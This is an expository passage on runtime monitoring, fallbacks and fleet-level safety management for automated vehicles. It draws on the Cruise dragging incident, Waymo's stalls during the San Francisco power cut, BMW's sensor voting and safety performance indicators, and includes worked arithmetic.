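The F-16 fighter has carried a system of this kind, called the automatic ground-collision avoidance system, since 2014. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. When recovery is about to become impossible, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it recovered a diving F-16 whose student pilot had lost consciousness in a hard turn and would almost certainly have died without the system. The US Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, though that count doesn't measure how often it failed or intervened needlessly.

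This success is hard to copy on the road. The ground does not move, and an aircraft that pulls up nearly always has empty air above it. A car has no direction that is nearly always safe, and its checker has to find moving obstacles that are on no map.

### Two sensors out of three

BMW's engineers address the checker's problem with different kinds of sensors. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, the vehicle ahead swerves around a car stopped between two lanes, and the BMW suddenly faces the stopped car. Their risk budget allows the BMW to fail to react in only one of every two million such encounters. Showing this by testing the complete car would take about two million encounters without a failure.

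Three channels, based on radar, camera and lidar, therefore share the job. Each channel tracks objects and checks whether the BMW is keeping a safe distance. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two channels request one, so it can still stop when one sensor is blind and does not stop because of a single false detection.

A separate example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 of them. Werling and colleagues estimate the miss probabilities as p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002, so that a sensor with no misses so far does not count as perfect. The vote fails if two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian, and the probability of that is

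p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about one in 91,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, the engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. If thick spray blinded two sensors together in one encounter in 10,000, the probability of failure would be ten times as high. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this. BMW's engineers try to keep failures independent by training the three channels on different data, but that cannot help if the same weather affects them all.

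In the production car, one channel combines data from all the sensors and plans a comfortable drive. The car switches to a fallback path if its state violates at least two safety constraints, each calculated from a single type of sensor. Werling and colleagues note that this design strongly resembles doer/checker/fallback.

### How long the switch can take

*Physical AI*, a survey of robotics (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), notes that how fast a response must be to be useful depends on the physical process. For a car, it depends largely on speed and braking. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that needs half a second to react to an alarm covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before it brakes. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it travels another 20² / (2 × 7) = 28.6 metres. It therefore needs about 39 metres to stop, before engineers add any safety margin.

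A monitor that has to gather evidence before raising an alarm makes the stopping distance longer. The certificate monitor in the earlier example raises its alarm at check 32, which takes 1.6 seconds at 20 checks a second. The car travels another 32 metres in that time, so it needs about 71 metres to stop.

The following table shows what happens if a stationary hazard first appears at various distances:

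| Distance to the hazard | Impact speed with an immediate alarm | Impact speed with an alarm after 1.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 11 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 50 m | No impact | 17 m/s |
| 60 m | No impact | 12 m/s |
| 75 m | No impact | No impact |

At this speed, then, the slow monitor cannot prevent a collision with a stationary object that first appears less than 71 metres ahead, such as a load that has just fallen off a lorry. If the object first appears within 42 metres, the monitor cannot even reduce the impact speed. These hazards require a faster, cruder rule, such as braking for any solid object in the lane.

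The slow monitor is still useful for problems that persist or develop gradually, such as a misaligned camera, worn brakes or worsening rain. For these, it can slow the car instead of stopping it. If the car has slowed to 12.8 metres per second (46 km/h) before the next hazard appears, it can stop within the original 39 metres even if the alarm takes 1.6 seconds.

The collision predictor EvoEye gave a median warning of 2.8 seconds at intersections. A car travelling at a steady 20 metres per second would cover 56 metres in that time, which is enough distance to stop if it brakes promptly. But half of the warnings gave less time, and a fallback has to work for those too.

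### Choosing a response by current risk

A fixed rule has to suit the worst conditions in which the machine may operate. If a wet road reduced the car's braking from 7 to 4 metres per second squared, its stopping distance from 20 metres per second would grow from 39 to 60 metres. A rule that allowed only the dry-road distance would be 21 metres too short in the rain, so a fixed rule has to assume a wet road, even though this makes the car more cautious than necessary in dry weather.

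*Dynamic risk management* replaces such fixed assumptions with estimates made during operation. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into a repeating cycle. One part of the software assesses what the machine can still do, given its condition and the weather, and another estimates how dangerous the current situation is. The software then uses both results to choose a response or adjust a parameter, such as the minimum distance to the car ahead. A fault that would call for a stop in dense traffic might call for only a lower speed on an empty road.

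Fraunhofer's essay describes a small driverless shuttle that stops whenever pedestrians come too close while it is moving faster than 5 km/h. In a crowd, this rule would keep the shuttle from ever setting off again. From a standstill, it therefore follows a different rule, creeping into gaps and monitoring whether people are paying attention and moving out of the way.

The underlying risk calculation resembles the one that engineers make at design time. Werling and colleagues multiply four quantities:

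injury rate = rate of the situation × probability of a wrong reaction × probability of a collision × probability of injury

One of their examples is a tree that falls between the BMW and the vehicle ahead. They estimate that this happens about 6 times in a billion hours of driving. Even if the car always hits the tree and one collision in ten causes a severe injury, that is 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours. They accept this risk and don't require the car to respond to falling trees.

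That rate is an average over all weather. Suppose trees fell only in storms, and storms made up 1% of driving hours. During a storm, the risk would be a hundred times the average, or 60 severe injuries per billion hours. A dynamic system could detect the storm and slow the car, but only if its designers had made wind one of the inputs. Otherwise, its risk estimate would be the same in a storm as on a calm day.

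The method's main weakness is that its designers must decide in advance which features of a situation affect risk. If a hazard involves none of these features, the risk estimate stays low, with no sign that anything is missing. The consequences may be worse than with a fixed rule, because dynamic risk management is meant to let a machine continue where a worst-case rule would stop it. For example, if the detector misses an animal, the lane could appear empty and therefore safe for a higher speed.

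Schneider and colleagues deal with this by keeping a conventional safety layer underneath, which must ensure safety even if the risk estimates are wrong. They present the scheme as a vision with some working components, not as a finished system. Fraunhofer's essay adds that the software in all such schemes follows rules that engineers wrote and does not judge for itself which risks are acceptable. A sensible rule can therefore still produce the wrong response if the software's description of the situation is mistaken.

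### Cruise's pull-over in October 2023

This happened to a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in the next lane and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned:

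| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 s | The robotaxi's software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
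| 5.8 s | Wheel slip makes the software abandon the manoeuvre |
| 8.8 s | The robotaxi comes to its final stop |

The car was travelling at 8.2 metres per second when she entered its lane. At the earlier example's deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed 4.8 of the 6.6 metres to stop, leaving about 0.2 seconds before braking had to begin. The software took 0.53 seconds to command braking. According to the investigators, immediate braking would have avoided the impact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes.

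Still, the emergency stop was a reasonable fallback. The software braked because something was in the lane, without having to identify what it was. The next response made the outcome much worse.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains how the car chose that response. After a collision, it would pull out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on who was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. This was a simple way to choose a response based on estimated risk. The software classified the collision as a side impact, and its rule for side impacts was to pull over.

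Koopman traces this error partly to a blind area close to the car. The software diagnosed the impact from the objects it had been tracking just beforehand, but the car's own body largely hid the pedestrian from the lidar. The choice of fallback thus depended on the same perception system that had already lost track of her. According to the technical investigation, as reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, a camera showed her feet and lower legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The investigation also found that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it had little reason to pull over, but a location error kept the software from registering this.

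As the car dragged her, her body resisted its motion and a wheel began to spin. The software could measure this without recognising a person. It treated the spin as a fault in the car's ability to move and stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

A human could not have prevented the pull-over, because the car began it 0.05 seconds after stopping. Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. He also proposes that, after a collision, no automated car should move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it.

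Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay still in the same situation. It estimated that, without the change, a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 cars. If each had driven 100 miles a day, the fleet would have reached 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years.

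The new response also has a drawback, because a car that stays still may block a lane. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA had already investigated Cruise over cars that braked too hard and cars that became stranded, and concluded that both can increase the risk of a crash. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier strandings may have encouraged Cruise's designers to make cars move out of the way quickly. He also points out that a "minimal risk condition", despite its name, is not necessarily the option with the least risk.

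### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes to ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

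Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, nobody waits long. If the rate rises to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute and contains 600 cars after half an hour. The last car then waits 15 minutes for an answer. These numbers are invented, because Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has per car.

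*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) instead refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the number of cars may be lower if some stalled more than once. Neither figure can be combined with the 7,000 successful crossings to calculate a failure rate, because a car may have stopped for several minutes and then crossed successfully.

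Some of the harm fell on people who had nothing to do with the cars. SFCTA's summary of a public hearing in March 2026 records that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved manually. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services. One ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In January, a Waymo representative had told California's utilities commission that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). That is consistent with the later count, but the number of instances is a poor measure of the harm when one of them involves an ambulance.

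Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and that the problem was an "operational management failure". This is a fair description of the backlog. But the software determines how often a car asks for confirmation and what it does while waiting for an answer, and Waymo set out to change both.

During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending the whole fleet information about power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. By the hearing in March, it also reported more training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline and a system for prioritizing urgent problems. It declined to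 say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

Information about power cuts should reduce the number of requests during the next one. It would do this partly by removing a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution, so the company needs evidence that its cars cross dark intersections safely without that check. The change also only addresses power cuts. An earthquake or a large evacuation could cause just as many cars to send requests at once for other reasons, and the same queue would form.

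### Fallbacks that fail together

In both cases, the event that made a fallback necessary also weakened it. The Cruise car's software needed to detect the pedestrian to choose a response, but she was too close for the lidar to detect her properly. The power cut made Waymo's cars all request help at the same time. A fallback is more reliable if it uses information and resources that the original problem doesn't affect, such as the wheel-slip signal in the Cruise car. Engineers can look for shared weaknesses by checking, for each alarm, which responses in the table would still work.

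A fault in the operator's own system can also stop many cars at once. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, which the police attributed to a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos of stopped robotaxis that other vehicles had rear-ended, although nobody reported any injuries.

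A safety analysis of a single car would miss much of this. If one car stops on an elevated road, traffic can usually get around it and a recovery crew can reach it, but a hundred cars stopping at once may block both the crew and each other. An operator therefore has to test its fallback on the whole fleet by simulating the loss of traffic lights, data links or central servers, and check how many cars can clear the road without human help.

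The lessons of the two San Francisco cases also conflict. After a collision, the safer course is to stay still until a human has checked, but in a city-wide emergency there may not be enough humans to check every car. Operators can partly resolve this by answering cars that may have hit someone before cars waiting at a dark traffic light. Cars in the second group also need something safe to do if no answer comes, such as moving to the kerb while their sensors and steering still work. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether Waymo's new system for urgent problems would achieve this in another power cut unless they know how many people are available to answer.

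## From one machine's alarm to a restriction on the fleet

A fallback protects the people around one machine, but the rest of the fleet runs the same software and may encounter the same hazard. Until a redesign is ready, the operator can only reduce that risk by limiting where, when or whether the fleet drives.

After the car reacts, it records the event and uploads the record, reviewers sort it from the others, and somebody decides what the fleet may still do. How quickly they have to work depends on the size of the fleet. A hazard that occurs once in a million kilometres would appear about every 5 days in a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day, but only every 500 days in a fleet of ten. The operator of the larger fleet discovers the hazard sooner but has much less time to act before it recurs.

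### What the record has to contain

Engineers need the sensor data from before the alarm to judge whether it was correct, and the data from after it to see what the fallback did and where the car ended up. They also need the software version, because cars may run different versions while an update rolls out across the fleet. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues note in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires makers to link such measurements to the version of the component that produced them.

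TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares the recorder in an automated car to an aircraft's black box. The recorder logs whether the automated system was driving, when it began an emergency manoeuvre and entered a minimal risk condition, and whether it prompted a human to take over. New UN rules require such a recorder and continuous monitoring by the manufacturer (UN News, 2026). An April 2026 correction to the draft made camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The final June text changed the recording specifications again (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so the interval may have changed.

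Seven seconds of images would have covered most of the Cruise collision. If the impact had triggered the recording, the images would have included the Nissan hitting the pedestrian 2.9 seconds earlier and the start of the pull-over, but they would have ended 1.8 seconds before the car's final stop. During the San Francisco power cut, the same window might have shown only a car waiting at a dark traffic light. To understand that event, engineers needed the log of requests to remote staff and the time each car waited for an answer.

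### Sorting false alarms from hazards

If 1,000 cars each raise two alarms a day and a reviewer needs five minutes per record, review takes 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Software can do a first pass, for instance by grouping records from the same place or with the same broken rule. But letting that software rely on the car's own description of the event is risky. Cruise's software labeled the pedestrian collision a side impact, so a program that sorted by label would have put the record among ordinary side impacts.

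A reviewer has to find out whether the alarm was correct, whether harm could have followed, and whether the hazard analysis already covers what happened:

| What the record shows | Category | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Glare on the lens, which the monitor treated as an obstacle | False alarm | Count it, and adjust the monitor if such alarms are frequent |
| A cyclist falls in front of the car, which stops and waits as designed | Known hazard | Add it to the count for this hazard |
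| A cyclist falls in front of the car, which stops and then sets off too early | New hazard, because the response was wrong | Investigate, and consider a restriction |
| A loose tarpaulin covers the windscreen of the car ahead, which the hazard analysis does not mention | New hazard | Investigate, and consider a restriction |

The two cyclist records begin the same way, so a reviewer who stopped watching once the car had braked would file both as known hazards. A misjudged frequency is even harder to spot, because each fall looks like a known hazard when viewed alone. Only a count can reveal that cyclists fall in front of the cars five times as often as the analysis assumed.

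A new hazard that a reviewer dismisses as a false alarm may stay hidden until somebody gets hurt. Operators can look for such mistakes by giving a random sample of dismissed records to a second reviewer. If the same measurement crosses its limit again before engineers have finished analysing the previous crossing, Ratiu and colleagues recommend taking precautions immediately.

### Events that raise no alarm

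Some of the worst failures produce no alert for operators to sort. If the detector misses a person and no monitor flags the error, the car drives on and its software registers nothing unusual. Operators learn of such events only from sources outside the car's software, such as a rider who felt a bump, a police officer who waved at a car that didn't stop, or a remote worker who saw something odd on a camera.

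A recorder that saves images only around a triggering event may have no images of the moment in question. Letting a call from a rider or a remote worker trigger a recording helps, but only if the call comes while the car still has the data in memory. A complaint that reaches the operator the next day may be too late.

These reports also give only a minimum count of incidents, because a rider may not bother to complain about a near miss and a pedestrian may not know whom to call. A rise in reports may just mean that the operator has made its phone number easier to find.

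### Safety performance indicators

Engineers can use a count to make decisions if they have agreed in advance on a limit and on what to do when the count exceeds it. For this purpose, UL 4600 calls for *safety performance indicators* (SPIs), each with a threshold tied to one claim in the safety case.

Koopman and Kane (2021) go through the definition part by part in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*. How smoothly a car corners is worth measuring for passengers' comfort, but it isn't an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it. A camera's 1% miss rate isn't an SPI by itself either, because whether that rate is acceptable depends on the other sensors and where the car drives. The miss rate becomes an SPI once engineers set a limit on it for that car and tie the limit to a safety claim.

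If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds as written. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can also be false while its SPI stays within the threshold. A large safety case contains too many claims to give each one an SPI.

*Lagging* indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. *Leading* indicators measure things that tend to come before harm, such as objects missed by a single sensor or unexpected activations of a fallback. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone.

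BMW's two-out-of-three vote shows why leading indicators are useful. If radar, camera and lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians, independently of each other, the vote fails for about one pedestrian in 3,400. If the camera's miss rate rises to 10%, the vote fails for about one in 480. Engineers who wait for the vote to fail may need thousands of encounters to notice the change, but a few hundred are enough if they track the camera's own misses.

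A car can't count the pedestrians it has missed, so this indicator needs a substitute. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, suggest estimating the detector's uncertainty, for example from how much an ensemble of networks disagrees about the same image. They also suggest using the time of day, the weather and the car's speed, which all affect how well the detector works. But networks trained on the same car-park images may all overlook an animal, and the uncertainty estimate would then be low because they agree.

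### From a crossed threshold back to a claim

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, trace the link from an SPI to a claim for automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. The trucks may use motorways and slip roads but may not drive in heavy snow. The main claim in this part of the safety case is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its operational design domain, for instance because it starts to snow. It depends on several narrower claims:

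- The truck correctly determines the type of road.
- It correctly determines how heavily it is snowing.
- It recognises from such information that it has left its operational design domain.
- It then carries out a manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition.

The SPI that Loba and colleagues attach to the snowfall claim measures how often the truck fails to detect snow. If that rate crosses its threshold, engineers can follow the structure upwards to see which other claims are in doubt. A truck that doesn't detect heavy snow won't start the manoeuvre, so the main claim fails too, even if the manoeuvre itself works perfectly. The claim about road types is unaffected. A second SPI, attached to the last claim in the list, measures the share of manoeuvres that end in a minimal risk condition.

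A crossed threshold leads to a root-cause analysis, which can result in a narrower operational design domain, different sensors or a new threshold. Loba and colleagues expect many of the crossings in the early months of a service to lead only to new thresholds and revised assumptions, which is plausible because early thresholds rest partly on guesses. But raising a threshold is also the easiest way to make a problem disappear from a report, so it is defensible only if engineers can show that the claim still holds at the new value.

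Ratiu and colleagues propose further indicators to check whether the SPIs themselves are effective. One flags every loss that happened without an earlier warning from a lower-level SPI. Such a loss points to a gap in the set of SPIs as well as a fault in the car. They present these checks as a starting point and have not yet validated them on a fleet.

### Updating confidence in a claim

Under the scheme so far, a claim stands until an SPI contradicts it, and a year of good driving makes it no stronger. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, instead attach a degree of confidence to each claim and update it while the car drives. Subjective logic describes confidence with three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. After r observations in favour of the claim and s against it, they are

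b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no observations at all, the uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as evidence comes in from either side.

The example is a detector for traffic cones at motorway roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then raised the uncertainty by hand, because the test images might not represent real roadworks well.

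In a driving simulator, a monitor checks every camera frame and records a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, it turns its counts into an opinion about the SPI. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 0.83 and a disbelief of 0, while one violation in ten frames gives 0.75 and 0.08. The uncertainty is 0.17 in both cases, because ten frames are not much evidence.

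The claim's opinion ω is then updated with the SPI's opinion ωₛ:

ω′ = ¬ωₛ ⊠ (ω ⊕ ωₛ)

The operation ⊕ pools the evidence from both opinions. The sign ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, so disbelief in the SPI becomes a challenge to the claim. The operation ⊠ then shifts some of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the strength of that challenge, and leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

On the simplest reading of this rule, the shifted share equals the SPI's disbelief. If we start from the test result without the extra uncertainty, one bad frame in a window of ten barely changes the pooled evidence, and the belief stays at 0.956. The challenge then moves a twelfth of that belief to disbelief, which leaves 0.876. It would take about 440 windows of ten good frames each to return the belief to 0.956.

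This lopsidedness is deliberate, because Herd and Heinemann want a violation to have an immediate effect, so that somebody looks into it. Ordinary statistics would treat the bad frame as one observation among thousands. The resulting number is therefore no longer the probability that the claim is true, and works better as a trigger for action. They suggest, for example, that an operator could step up its response when disbelief passes a limit, and act only if a drop in confidence lasts, to avoid changing the fleet's rules back and forth.

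The example also shows how much the monitor depends on the SPI. If the detector missed four cones out of ten in every frame, every frame would still count as a success, and confidence in the detector would rise even though it was performing far worse than in testing. The published monitor also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so driving along an empty road increases confidence in the detector. Both problems are easy to correct once someone notices them.

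A harder problem is that the monitor compares the detector's output with the true positions of the cones, which are known in a simulator but not on the road. The method also treats successive windows as independent, although a cone hidden behind another may stay hidden for several windows. Herd and Heinemann demonstrated the update on a few simulated scenes and did not test whether it would help an operator make better decisions.

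### How many events are too many

Evidence about rare events usually comes from counting them over the distance driven by the whole fleet. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes *statistical process control*, which tracks such measurements over time, among its methods for monitoring cars in service. It is difficult to tell a real change in these measurements from bad luck.

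Suppose the safety case assumes one event of some kind per million kilometres. If events happen independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k events when λ are expected is

P(k) = e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!

In the first million kilometres λ is 1, so the probability of three or more events is

1 − e⁻¹ · (1 + 1 + 1/2) ≈ 0.08

The table compares this with a fleet whose true rate is three times the assumed one:

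| Events in the first million km | Probability if the assumed rate is right | Probability if the true rate is three times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 80% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 58% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 35% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 18% |

An operator that waits for four events before restricting the fleet will seldom do so by mistake, but it will miss a tripled rate in the first million kilometres about two times in three. One compromise is to investigate at three events and restrict the fleet at four. Even thresholds this strict can produce false alarms when an operator tracks many SPIs. If 50 independent SPIs each had a 2% chance of a false crossing, the chance of at least one would be over 60%.

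The Poisson calculation also assumes that events are independent. The nearly 1,600 long stoppages during the San Francisco power cut were not, because they shared one cause. In such a case, engineers should count the causes separately from the cars affected.

Koopman and Kane discuss a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. A single incident doesn't show that the budget is wrong, because it may be the one the safety case allows for. Engineers have to look at the whole fleet's history to find out. But if the budget is right, the chance of an incident in the first million kilometres is only about 1%, so one that early is already a reason to doubt the safety case.

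### When one event is enough

Counting events tests whether their rate is as low as the safety case assumes. Sometimes the record of a single event shows a worse problem, that the car acted as programmed and would do the same again.

The Cruise collision was such a case, because every other Cruise car was also programmed to pull over after a side impact. The high end of the company's estimate of how often this could recur was ten times the low end, and counting could have narrowed that range only after more collisions of the same kind.

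An operator can roughly estimate the risk of leaving a fleet unrestricted until a hazard is fixed. Suppose the hazard seriously injures someone once in 10 million kilometres, the fleet drives 200,000 km a day, and a fix takes 25 days. The fleet would drive 5 million kilometres in that time, with an expected 0.5 further serious injuries and about a 39% chance of at least one. The operator can weigh that risk against the drawbacks of a restriction even while the injury rate is still very uncertain.

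This reasoning applies only when the cause lies in the design the vehicles share. If a drunk driver hits a robotaxi stopped at a red light, the injuries may be just as severe, but restricting the robotaxis would do very little to prevent similar crashes. When the cause is unclear, as it often is in the first hours, a short halt gives engineers time to read the record before another car can repeat the event.

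### Restrictions and their costs

An interim restriction should cover the circumstances in which the hazard occurs and as little else as possible. Ratiu and colleagues list responses that range from lower speeds through *geofences*, which are digital boundaries that a car may not cross, to grounding the fleet. The main kinds compare as follows:

| Restriction | When it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
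| Close an area | The hazard belongs to a place, such as an underpass that floods | People there lose the service, and other trips need detours |
| Stop in certain weather | Rain, snow or fog brings on the hazard | The service disappears at short notice, perhaps when demand is highest |
| Lower the speed | The car detects or stops too late | Trips take longer, and a slow car may hold up traffic |
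| Exclude a road type | The hazard occurs only on motorways, for instance | Some trips become impossible, and others move to streets with hazards of their own |
| Halt the whole fleet | The cause is unknown, or the hazard could occur anywhere | All service stops, and so does the supply of new data from the road |

For the car in the earlier stopping-distance example, lowering the speed from 20 to 15 metres per second shortens the stopping distance from 39 to 24 metres. A 10-kilometre trip at a steady speed then takes about 11 minutes instead of 8. That delay seems modest, but in other cases a speed limit can make a service nearly useless.

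BMW's engineers ran into this problem at the design stage. In one example from Werling and colleagues, a vehicle from a congested neighbouring lane pulls in front of the BMW. The estimated injury risk from this scenario alone was about ten times the total allowed for all scenarios, mostly because of the BMW's speed. At higher speeds, all three sensor channels detected the other vehicle later, and the car took longer to stop. A lower top speed would have fixed this, but drivers could then have used the system far less often. The engineers instead limited how much faster the BMW may drive than the traffic in the next lane, which lets it drive at normal speed outside this dangerous situation.

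Engineers have to understand the hazard before they can find such a narrow restriction, so it is seldom available on the first day. An operator may have to begin with a broad restriction and narrow it as the analysis progresses. Starting with a narrow restriction and broadening it later is cheaper, but it leaves people exposed while the operator learns that the restriction was too narrow.

A restriction can also rely on the component that has failed. If the trucks in Loba and colleagues' example often fail to detect snow, instructing them to stop in light snow as well as heavy snow will not help much. The operator's control centre would have to recall the trucks based on forecasts or readings from roadside stations.

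When an operator halts a fleet, the cars should leave the road in stages, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. Stopping every car on the spot would repeat the Baidu outage in Wuhan. Operators of software agents can go through the same sequence of alarm, halt and partial return. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal access to a long-running model after new kinds of failure, and later restored limited access with added monitoring.

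Once a restriction is in force, someone has to check that it works. If the same SPI or one attached to a higher claim keeps crossing its threshold, Ratiu and colleagues would tighten the restriction at once, to a full halt if necessary. The check has to use events per kilometre, because a fleet that drives half as far will have fewer events even if the restriction does nothing. A period without events may also be weak evidence that the restriction works, since a fleet averaging three events per million kilometres still has a 41% chance of driving 300,000 km without one.

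### Criteria set in advance

Restricting a fleet costs money immediately, while the harm it prevents is uncertain and may never become visible. Managers who start discussing thresholds for a restriction after an event will therefore be under pressure to wait for more data. Agreeing on the thresholds before release can reduce that pressure.

In their analysis of BMW's motorway system, Werling and colleagues accept that they may have overlooked hazardous scenarios, that real conditions may differ from their assumptions, and that traffic may change over time, possibly because of automated cars themselves. In their example of field monitoring, a dedicated team works around the clock and analyses every minimal risk manoeuvre by any car in the customer fleet. If unexpected incidents cluster in a region or on a stretch of road, criteria written beforehand require the system to be shut down there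 immediately.

This is a leading indicator, since most such manoeuvres end without harm. It also keeps the reviewers' task manageable, because they look only at events in which the car stopped driving normally. The team would not learn this way about a car that missed an obstacle and drove on, so BMW needs other sources for those events. Werling and colleagues report that the system operates within expected norms, but they do not publish the criteria or the number of manoeuvres, or say whether the company has ever closed a road.

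The arrangement is also easier for BMW than for a robotaxi operator. When BMW shuts its system down on a stretch of motorway, the driver takes the wheel and the journey continues. A robotaxi has no driver, so closing an area means turning passengers away and getting the cars out. This gives the operator more reason to hesitate, which makes written criteria more valuable, but the operator will also want to set the thresholds higher. Regulators can intervene themselves where the law lets them demand reports or order a halt.

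## Finding the cause and changing the design

An interim restriction gives engineers time to change the design. They start by reproducing the event, finding its cause and searching for variants. Then they revise the hazard analysis and the requirements, change the car, and update its monitors and safety case to match. Esen and Liao carried out only some of these steps for the parking car that failed to detect an animal, and proposed the rest.

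### What the valet parking study demonstrated

Esen and Liao's monitor, FuzzOD, checks whether the object detector's output is consistent with depth and motion estimates that a second neural network makes from the camera images. It converts any disagreement into a risk level with fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth instead of yes or no. An animal that the detector misses can therefore still raise the risk level, without the monitor having to recognise it as an animal.

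| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The detector usually misses animals | Shown in simulation, without a miss rate |
| The monitor raises the risk level and signals a stop | Shown in simulation, without a success rate |
| Engineers collect images that include animals | Proposed |
| Engineers retrain the detector on them | Proposed |
| The retrained detector recognises animals | Expected of the next version, not tested |

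Esen and Liao did retrain the detector for a different purpose. Ordinary training rewards the detector for drawing a box that closely matches an object's outline, even if the box cuts off part of a pedestrian. They changed the scoring so that a box had to contain the whole person, and trained the detector for ten more passes through the data. The retrained detector made about as many accurate predictions as one trained the ordinary way, but far fewer unsafe ones, so further training can make it safer around pedestrians, which it could already recognise. Whether it would learn to recognise animals remains untested.

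### Reproducing the event and finding its cause

The animal appeared in a simulator, so Esen and Liao could rerun the scene whenever they liked. The operator of a real car has to start with the recording. Playing it through new software shows whether the detector now finds the animal, but not whether the car would avoid it, because the recorded images don't change when the software brakes. To test that, engineers have to rebuild the scene in a simulator, where braking changes the images that follow.

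The simulator also has to include the part that failed. *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (Nouri, 2026), a Chalmers University of Technology doctoral thesis supported by Volvo Cars, describes two simulators. Esmini gives the driving software a correct list of nearby objects, so it can test planning but cannot reproduce a failure to detect an animal. CARLA generates camera, lidar and radar data, so detection errors can occur in the simulation.

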